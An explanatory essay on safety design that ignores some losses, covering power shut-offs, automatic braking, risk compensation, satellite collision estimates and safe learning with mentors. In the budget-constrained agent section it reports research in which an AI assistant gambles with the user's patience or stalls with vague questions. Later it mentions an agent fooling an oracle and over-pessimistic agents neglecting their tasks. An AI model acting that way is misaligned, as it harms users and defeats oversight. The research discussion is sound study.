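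Shutting off a power line prevents it from starting a fire, but people depend on electricity for medical equipment, water pumps and warnings. During the largest shut-off, the Federal Communications Commission recorded more than half of the mobile phone sites in Marin County as out of service, which made it harder to warn people about fires. At the time, a large fire was forcing evacuations in the next county.

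It is uncertain how many deaths such a shut-off might cause. In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that New York's two-day blackout in August 2003 led to about 90 extra deaths among some eight million people. At the same rate, a blackout for two million people would lead to about 22. To save lives on balance, a shut-off would then have to lower the chance of a disaster like the Camp Fire by at least 25 percentage points. That threshold is probably too high for California, because New York's blackout came in hot weather and without notice. But the number of people cut off still belongs in the calculation, because expected deaths rise with it.

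The model in *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages Through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald, 2020) chooses which lines to switch off by weighting the electricity delivered against the total fire risk of the lines left on. The ratio of the two weights plays the same role as K/c in the edge problem, and someone still has to choose it. Rhodes and Roald later added, in work with Carleton Coffrin, that a shut-off also removes spare routes from the network when faults are most likely, so one unexpected failure can cut off many more people.

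The California Public Utilities Commission concluded in 2021 that the state's three large electric utilities had not properly weighed the harm to the public before shutting off power in late 2019 to reduce the risk of wildfires.

### The driver behind

Automatic emergency braking is a test of the assumption that other drivers don't react, or at least that they react in time. It makes a car less likely to hit the vehicle in front, but the driver behind may not expect the car to stop.

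*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared the police-reported crash rates of cars with and without such systems. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead half as often, but other vehicles hit them from behind 20% more often. If cars without the system have 100 crashes of each kind, the same number of cars with it have 50 and 120. The total falls by 15%, from 200 to 170, so the system passes the test on crash counts, but the benefit is well below the 50% reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead. The increase in crashes from behind isn't inevitable, since cars with braking that worked only at low speeds were hit from behind 12% less often than cars without it.

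Software can also brake when it shouldn't. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) lists a recall of 1,194 Cruise systems that might brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which could lead to a rear-end collision.

### People who spend the extra safety

Drivers may respond to a safety device by taking more risk. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, the economist Sam Peltzman (1975) argued that this response had cancelled the benefit of the equipment that US law required in new cars, such as seat belts and collapsible steering columns. He found no overall fall in road deaths attributable to the rules. In his figures, some car occupants' lives were saved, but there were more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

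If a device makes crashes less harmful, drivers give up less safety for each minute they save by speeding, so they have an incentive to speed more. But only a large response would cancel the benefit. If a device cuts the harm per mile by 30%, total harm stays the same only if drivers change their behavior in ways that would have raised it by 43% without the device. Drivers must also notice the device to respond to it. They can feel better brakes at every junction but may never think about a collapsible steering column.

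Anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer, are therefore the better test. In the 1980s, researchers in Munich followed a taxi fleet in which only some cars had them. The two groups of taxis had accidents at about the same rate. Observers who rode as passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, recorded sharper cornering, poorer lane-keeping and more near-conflicts in the taxis with anti-lock brakes. The trial is good evidence that some drivers respond to a device they can feel. It is weaker evidence about ordinary motorists, because taxi drivers are paid for fast trips and use their brakes all day.

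Later evidence counts against full compensation as a general law. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used the different dates on which American states introduced their laws to estimate the effects. They found that belt use reduced deaths among car occupants and that deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not rise, contrary to Peltzman's theory. Kahane and Dang (2009), of the US road safety regulator, found that anti-lock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes but reduced cars' involvement in non-fatal crashes by 6%. A designer should therefore expect compensation to offset anywhere from none to all of the benefit, depending on the device. Harm to people outside the car should be measured separately, because they bear any added risk without gaining from the faster driving.

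### An agent that cannot lose more than it has

In all these cases the designer or operator left someone else's losses out of the calculation. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent can come to do the same even when it is told only to maximise expected reward.

Their agent has a budget b. Each reward or loss R changes the budget, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. The agent therefore never records a loss greater than b. Its value function is

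V(b) = maximum over actions of { E[ max(−b, R) ] + Σ P(b′)·V(b′) }

where the sum covers only next-step budgets b′ above zero. The first term favours gambling, because the agent ignores any loss beyond b. The second favours caution, because an agent with no budget collects no future rewards.

One of their examples is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays 1. The gold coin pays 10 or loses 10 with equal probability, so it pays zero on average. An agent that starts with 1 and plays as well as it can after its first choice has the following expected final wealth.

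| Rounds | Gold first | Silver first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 |

The agent gambles in a short game, because it has few later rounds to protect, and takes silver, the certain payment, in a long one. If the agent's owner has to pay whatever the agent can't, the strategy that is best for the agent in a three-round game gives the owner an average final balance of 1.25, compared with 4 from taking silver every time.

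Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. An agent with a small budget ignores how bad the bad outcomes are if its horizon is short, but accepts lower rewards to survive if its horizon is long. Once its budget can absorb any possible run of losses, it picks the action with the highest average reward.

They illustrate both errors with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A vague question always adds 1 to the budget. A moderate answer adds 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, while a very detailed answer adds 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise. The average gains are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best for the user. But with a budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant can lose at most 10, so its average gains become 1, 8 and 9 and it gives the detailed answer. It would do the same with any budget below 50. With a small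 budget and many rounds left, it instead asks vague questions until it has built up some patience.

Penalties do not deter this agent because it ignores any loss beyond its budget, so raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 changes nothing. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding the outcomes of a safer action instead. In the one-round coin game, a bonus of more than 3.5 for the silver coin's outcome is enough. The method is guaranteed to work only if the safer action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. The assistant's moderate and detailed answers can both please the user, so a bonus for a pleased user rewards both. The vague question has its own outcome, and a large enough bonus for that outcome makes the assistant harmless but much less useful.

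Their other proposal is a longer planning horizon. It worked in the coin game, where ten rounds made the agent choose silver, but a longer horizon can also make an agent with a small budget too cautious. A fixed horizon also runs out, so unless the designer keeps moving it forward, the agent reaches its last few rounds and may gamble again.

Whether penalties fail also depends on how much of the loss the agent counts. A designer who writes the objective directly can subtract the full loss when the agent enters the failure state, even if that loss exceeds the agent's budget. The one-off penalty K in the mountain road example works this way, so the agent gains no advantage from being unable to cover the loss. The problem is harder when the agent works out for itself what it stands to lose.

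Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested five language models that were current in 2025 on the coin game. Given plenty of time to think, the three reasoning models took gold in the three-round game and silver in the ten-round game. Told to answer quickly, they took silver in the three-round game too, as did the two models without extended reasoning. These results fit the theory, but the researchers present the test only as an illustration. Another reason for caution is that, in the printed answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice in the ten-round game by counting the full loss of 10 against itself, which it had not done in the three-round game. The models were also told only that play stops when the money runs out, not who pays any debt.

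The theory assumes a single resource, known probabilities and perfect planning, but its central point also applies to organisations. PG&E was already in bankruptcy over its wildfire liabilities when it shut off power in October 2019. California law made it pay for fires that its equipment started, while its customers bore most of the losses from a blackout. A company in that position has a reason to switch off too many lines, even if everyone who works there wants to protect the public.

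### Counting, limiting and auditing

The most direct remedy is to add the missing failures to the objective. Even a poor estimate of the new penalty helps a great deal in the corridor, although designers often resist adding penalties they can't estimate well. If the correct penalty for a fall at B is 10,000 and the designer guesses 1,000, the agent stands 4.15 from A and its expected loss from falls is about 340. That loss would be 210 with the correct penalty and is 1,780 with B left out. The error would be more serious with heavier tails or a second penalty that is wrong by a factor of thousands. The larger weakness is that designers can't add a failure they haven't thought of. Waymo's designers knew about dark traffic lights, and their cars had handled smaller power cuts, but the shared queue became a hazard only when hundreds of cars needed it.

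A designer can avoid choosing penalties by setting a separate limit on each failure. In the corridor, the strictest limit that the agent can meet on both sides is a failure probability of 0.00135. A limit of 0.0001 on each side would require 7.44 standard deviations of room, and there are only six. The agent then can't meet both limits, and the designer can't tell from them which to relax. But the designer does learn from the conflict that the corridor is too narrow, whereas an agent with a penalty only for A would have chosen a position without any warning. Limits also don't account for severity. Under a cap on the number of stalled cars, a car stalled outside a fire station counts the same as one stalled in a quiet street.

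An audit measures total harm after the change, whichever failure caused it. For automatic braking, that means counting crashes in which the equipped car is hit as well as those in which it hits something. For a power shut-off, it means comparing deaths from all causes with those in similar weeks. An audit can reveal failures that nobody listed and reactions that nobody predicted, but it needs records designed for the purpose, and San Francisco's were not. SFMTA asks the regulator to require companies to disclose the number, length and location of stalls, and to test their emergency plans in exercises with city agencies. Through an exercise, the city can find out before an earthquake whether anyone answers the phone.

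Audits work worst for the rarest harms. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 30 million miles without one. For a rate of once in 100 million miles, the upper end of Cruise's estimate, it has to drive about 300 million. If the company changes its software in the meantime, the miles already driven may no longer be good evidence of how safe the current cars are.

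## Catastrophes the agent has never observed

The mileage figures for robotaxis follow from a rule about failure-free trials. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p equals 3/n. After n failure-free trials, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes three million failure-free trials. Few designers can run that many, so most of the probabilities used to set safety margins come from a model.

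### Extrapolating from ordinary gusts

An agent at a cliff edge can estimate how likely a dangerous gust is without ever falling. It can measure every gust, fit a curve to the measurements and extend the curve to sizes it has never recorded. The estimate then depends heavily on the choice of curve.

With K = 10,000, c = 1 and normal gusts, the best margin was 4.07 and the chance of falling was 2.3 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose the gusts really follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, scaled to the same variance. The two curves almost agree at two standard deviations, which a gust exceeds 2.0% of the time under the t distribution and 2.3% under the normal one. At 4.07 the t distribution gives a chance of 0.0029, about 125 times the normal figure. The agent's expected cost is then 33, not the 4.3 it calculated. Had it known the right curve, it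 would have kept a margin of 8.9, at an expected cost of 12. (Conditional value at risk at α = 0.05 allows for outcomes twenty times as likely as the model predicts, so it would not cover an error of this size.)

A thousand tries at 4.07 without a failure would be evidence against this particular t distribution, which would produce such a record only 5% of the time. The same record would be only weak evidence for the normal curve, because a true failure rate of one in a thousand, more than 40 times the rate the normal curve predicts, would still produce no failures 37% of the time.

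### When worse data lower the computed risk

Satellite operators have a model of their errors, but it can mislead them in another way. Before a close approach, tracking gives an estimated miss distance D with a standard deviation S, which we take to be the same in every direction. A collision happens if the true distance is below R, the combined radius of the two objects. When S is much larger than R, the computed probability of collision is roughly

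(R²/2S²) · e^(−D²/2S²).

As S grows, the second factor rises towards 1, because a direct hit becomes compatible with the data. The first factor shrinks, because the same probability spreads over a larger area, so less of it falls on the target. The results for R = 5 metres and D = 100 metres are as follows:

| Uncertainty S | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 70 m | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
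| 200 m | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 500 m | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 m | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

An operator who manoeuvres only when the estimated collision probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 would do so at an uncertainty of 200 metres but not at 500, even though only the tracking has got worse. Engineers call this effect *probability dilution*.

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that when the uncertainty in two satellites' relative position (S) is ten times their combined radius (R), the computed collision probability can't exceed 0.5%, even if the best estimate is a direct hit. The operator will therefore always calculate at least a 99.5% chance of safety, whether or not the satellites are about to collide. Ratios above ten are normal, because the uncertainty is usually hundreds of metres and satellites are only metres across.

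A lower threshold catches collisions at greater uncertainty, but it still misses them all once the uncertainty is large enough. NASA's collision-risk group at the time treated probabilities above 4.4 in 10,000 as high risk. Balch and his co-authors calculated that this threshold would flag 91% of impending head-on collisions when the ratio of uncertainty to combined radius was 10, 65% when it was 20 and none when it was above 33.74. For a combined radius of five metres, it would miss every collision until the uncertainty fell below 170 metres. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would miss every collision above about 350 metres of uncertainty, and Starlink's threshold would do so above about 6.5 kilometres.

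Balch and colleagues trace the problem to a basic rule of probability, which assigns any belief withheld from "collision" to "no collision". Their *false confidence theorem* generalises this. For any true value and any level of belief short of certainty, there is a false proposition to which the usual methods will almost always assign at least that much belief. The proof takes a tiny region around the true value. The proposition that the value lies outside this region is false, but the region is so small that nearly all the probability falls outside it. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because many such propositions are of no interest to anyone, but "the satellites will miss each other" is one that matters a great deal.

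Their remedy is to draw a region around each satellite that contains its true position with a chosen confidence, and to manoeuvre whenever the two regions come within R of each other. With regions of four standard deviations, at most 0.227% of real collision courses would go undetected if the errors are normally distributed and unbiased. Poor tracking enlarges the regions, so it leads to more manoeuvres under this rule.

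### Replies from statisticians and operators

Elkantassi and Davison (2021) deny in *Space Oddity?* that there is a paradox. Once the paths are fixed, the true probability of collision is either 0 or 1, and the computed figure is an estimate that approaches the right answer as the data improve. They agree that the estimate is poor, because noise usually makes the objects appear farther apart than they are. In one simulation, the formula gave about 1 in 1,000 when centred on the true path, but a quarter of the estimates from noisy data were below 1 in 10,000. They prefer to estimate the miss distance and test whether it exceeds a safety threshold.

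They also point out that the standard calculation amounts to a Bayesian one that starts by treating every position in an infinite plane as equally likely, which implies that the other object is almost certainly far away. A Bayesian could therefore blame dilution on this starting assumption rather than on the use of probability. Statisticians also disagree about whether dilution is a special case of false confidence. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) treats it as one, whereas *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that the two are different. The 2023 paper cites a simulation by Cunen and colleagues of a borderline collision, in which another measure of confidence stayed near 0.5 on average however noisy the data were.

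In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman defend the existing practice. They compare the problem to two cars somewhere in a large car park, which are probably not side by side, but only because any two cars rarely are. They accept that a diluted probability doesn't prove the satellite is safe, but recommend treating it like any other collision probability. A manoeuvre can jam a thruster and interrupts the satellite's work, so they want evidence of danger before making one.

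Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, write that about 92% of the objects that could disable a satellite in low orbit are too small to track, so operators already face risks they can't see. That is a weak reason to accept a risk they could avoid. Hejduk and Snow's better argument is that an operator with bad data can't tell which manoeuvre would make the satellite safer.

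Much of this dispute arises because one side asks whether the computed collision probabilities are right on average, and the other asks whether a threshold on them catches the encounters that end in collision. If an operator ignores a million encounters with a computed probability of 1 in 100,000 each, and the probabilities are right on average, about ten will end in collision and the threshold will have caught none of them. The probabilities may not be right even on average. Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that adding them up may not give the long-term frequency of collisions. Both sides recommend gathering more tracking data before deciding, when there is time. A low probability computed from poor data is a reason to gather more, which usually takes fewer resources than a manoeuvre.

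### Learning when one mistake is final

An agent that learns by trial and error gets its data from its own actions, so it can't always gather more data before trying an action. As Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, an untried action might lead to a very good outcome or a disaster, and an agent that can learn only by trying has no way to predict which.

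Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. It usually measures *regret*, the gap between the agent's results and those of a good policy, and counts an algorithm as successful if its regret per round approaches zero. An algorithm that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds and 10,000 in a hundred million would meet this standard. If any one of those mistakes could be fatal, total regret has to approach zero, not just regret per round.

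Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the agent a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over a robotic vehicle. In each round t, the agent observes an input xₜ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff μₜ is the probability of getting through that round without catastrophe. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of surviving all T rounds, so

regret = Π μₜ(xₜ, mentor's action) − Π μₜ(xₜ, agent's action).

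The agent never observes the benefit of lowering its risk. When a vehicle gets round a bend, the outcome doesn't show whether its chance of doing so was 90% or 100%.

To learn anything from the mentor, the agent has to carry advice over from one situation to another. The paper assumes *local generalisation*:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′)

where π is the mentor's policy and L is a constant. Following the mentor's advice for a slightly different wind, for example, can lower the chance of survival only slightly.

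This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent that comes to ask its mentor only rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. The agent also needs to know what kind of rule the mentor follows, and the rule must be simple enough to learn.

For example, suppose the mentor stops the vehicle whenever the wind exceeds some limit, and the agent knows there is a limit but not what it is. The agent has to ask only when the wind speed is between the strongest wind in which the mentor has kept driving and the weakest in which the mentor has stopped. If wind speeds are uniformly distributed over a range and the limit is in the middle, the agent asks about 14 times in the first thousand rounds and about 27 in the first million, and it never does anything the mentor would not.

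An opponent who chose the wind speeds could keep picking values inside the gap, forcing the agent to keep asking or guessing. The main theorem shows that this can't happen if the mentor's rule comes from a class with finite *Littlestone dimension*, meaning that no opponent can force more than a fixed number of mistakes. It also can't happen if the class is simple in a weaker sense, with finite *VC dimension*, and the inputs are random enough that no opponent can choose them precisely. Under either condition, the agent's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks both go to zero as T grows. So an agent that can ask for help can still learn, when mistakes are fatal, any rule that is learnable when they are harmless.

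### What a question costs

Each request for help has an action cost, since it takes the mentor's time and delays the task. As with an avoidance manoeuvre, a risk-neutral agent should ask a question with cost q whenever acting alone would add more than q/K to the chance of catastrophe.

The theorem does not determine the penalty for asking the mentor a question. It guarantees that questions become rare, but if their rate falls slowly, the total can still be large. It also assumes that the mentor always answers in time, which Waymo's remote workers could not do during the power cut.

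### Irreversible steps on the way to a goal

In most tasks, the agent has to earn reward as well as survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to Markov decision processes with both requirements. The agent's actions can make parts of the environment permanently unreachable, nobody resets it, and it may never see the same state twice.

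The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm that works well when mistakes are harmless. It asks for help when the current state is unfamiliar, meaning farther than a distance r from every state in its experience. In familiar states, it relies on advice borrowed from a nearby state, which can be wrong by up to L·r. Halving r halves the possible harm but makes the agent ask for help in more states.

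The proof has three steps. It first converts an algorithm that receives the right answer after every round into one that receives answers only when it asks. Adding the unfamiliarity rule turns this into an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. The last step leaves the algorithm unchanged, because any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This would be false for a single task, since a parked car avoids catastrophe but earns no reward. Under the same kinds of assumption as before, the average regret and the rate of questions both go to zero.

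These guarantees weaken quickly as the number of dimensions of the state space, n, increases. The bound on regret over T steps grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 in one dimension and about 530,000 in ten. Familiar examples have to cover the space, and dividing it into cells of width 0.1 produces ten cells for a line of length 1 but ten billion for a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.

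Local generalisation is the easiest assumption to challenge. Two camera images can be almost identical except that a traffic light is red in one and green in the other. Plaut and his co-authors reply that the assumption only has to hold for some way of describing situations, which may be far more abstract than pixels. Still, an agent that mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, as Cruise's software did, will not ask for help when it should.

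### Oracles, advisers and pessimists

Another approach asks the questions during training. An oracle, perhaps a person assisted by other AI systems, can judge whether any imagined sequence of observations and actions is catastrophic. Before each real run, the program searches for a situation in which the agent would act catastrophically, trains the agent on it and searches again until it finds none. The agent never consults the oracle in the real world, where there may be no time to ask.

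The scheme assumes that the oracle recognises catastrophes and that some policy avoids them whatever the environment does. A complete search would take exponentially long, so in practice an adversarial program has to look for bad cases, and it may miss some. A capable agent might also do something disastrous that looks harmless to the oracle.

The oracle also has to decide which disasters count against the agent. If every disaster counted, the agent would have reason to neglect its task and work on predicting remote dangers and building defences against them. A delivery robot, for example, might guard the street against fires instead of making deliveries. The oracle therefore has to exclude catastrophes that the agent could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented. The objective then depends again on a judgement about how much caution is enough, much as it does with a finite penalty.

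In Kosoy's work on delegation (2019), the agent hands difficult decisions to an adviser and can eventually outperform that adviser. As Plaut and colleagues summarise it, the adviser must take only safe actions and must sometimes take the best one. The agent has to update its beliefs over a finite list of possible worlds, which is unrealistic for most real tasks. It is also hard for the adviser to take only safe actions when danger is already present, because every delay is then unsafe.

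A variant of the delegation result relaxes that requirement in dangerous states. Suppose disarming a device takes a 30-digit binary code, and each key press has a 1 in 24 million chance of setting it off. An adviser who can recognise the right code but must search for it at random would need around a billion presses and would almost certainly fail. An agent that knew the code was on a short list could try each candidate and let the adviser confirm the right one, at very little risk. The agent can avert a catastrophe that its adviser could not, but only because the true world, the one with the right code, was among those it considered.

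Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent (2020) keeps many models of the world, plans for the worst of those it still finds plausible, and can defer to a mentor. If one plausible model predicts that a bridge will collapse, the agent avoids the bridge or asks the mentor. Plaut and his co-authors note that such Bayesian methods require the agent's initial models to include the true world, or something close to it, and the agent to be able to compute its updated beliefs. They also object that Cohen and Hutter's measure of reward compares policies from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that had already ruined its prospects would still score well if it then did as well as it could. The more models the agent takes seriously, the more often one of them will predict disaster, so extreme pessimism also makes the agent neglect its task.

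### Fear as a separate signal

Animals have to explore without constant guidance from a mentor. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2024) studies whether a separate fear system helps. In its model, an *instrumental* system learns the value of each action from both rewards and punishments. A *Pavlovian* system learns only how much punishment to expect in each place, and pushes the agent to withdraw. The agent weights fear by ω and the instrumental values by 1 − ω.

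ω was fixed in some simulations, while in others it rose and fell with the average size of the agent's recent prediction errors, so fear was strongest when outcomes were hard to predict. The agent had to cross a grid to a goal with a reward of 1, past squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1, and one move in ten went wrong. Over 1,000 episodes, a fixed ω of 0.5 reduced the total pain but made the agent slower to reach the goal. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both pain and speed, because it avoided pain so strongly that it neglected the goal. The agent with a varying ω was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5, and much faster.

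Fear can also make the agent miss a better reward. In a T-shaped maze, one arm led to a reward of 0.1 and the other to a reward of 1, past squares with penalties totaling at least 0.5. The agent without fear chose each arm about equally often, since the delay made them nearly equal in value. As the fixed ω rose, the agent chose the small reward more often. Mahajan and his co-authors see a benefit in this, because a later reward can't erase the separate memory of punishment.

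They then tested 28 people in virtual reality. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish changed colour and the participant had 2.5 seconds to touch it or pull back. The wrong choice usually brought a mild electric shock. For two of the four kinds of jellyfish, the chance of a shock in the first half was 50% whatever the participant chose. In the second half, the correct choice avoided the shock 80% of the time for all four. Participants received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from guessing.

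The direct measures of choices and reaction times showed no statistically significant effect of fear. The support is modest and comes from model fitting, where a flexible ω explained both choices and reaction times better than a fixed one. Uncertainty only ever fell during the experiment, so the design can't easily separate its effect from that of practice. Mahajan and colleagues also concede that a single system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly.

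The simulations reasonably support being most cautious early on and relaxing as outcomes become predictable. But in them the agent can feel pain many times and carry on. An agent that has walked along a cliff a thousand times without falling has had no surprises there, so its ω drops although the cliff is as deadly as before. An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar places would fail there too. The researchers trained the simulated agent before it entered the grid to know how to withdraw from each square, as a stand-in for reflexes that animals inherit. A machine near a cliff similarly needs a warning from its designer or mentor, because it can't learn from a fall that destroys it.
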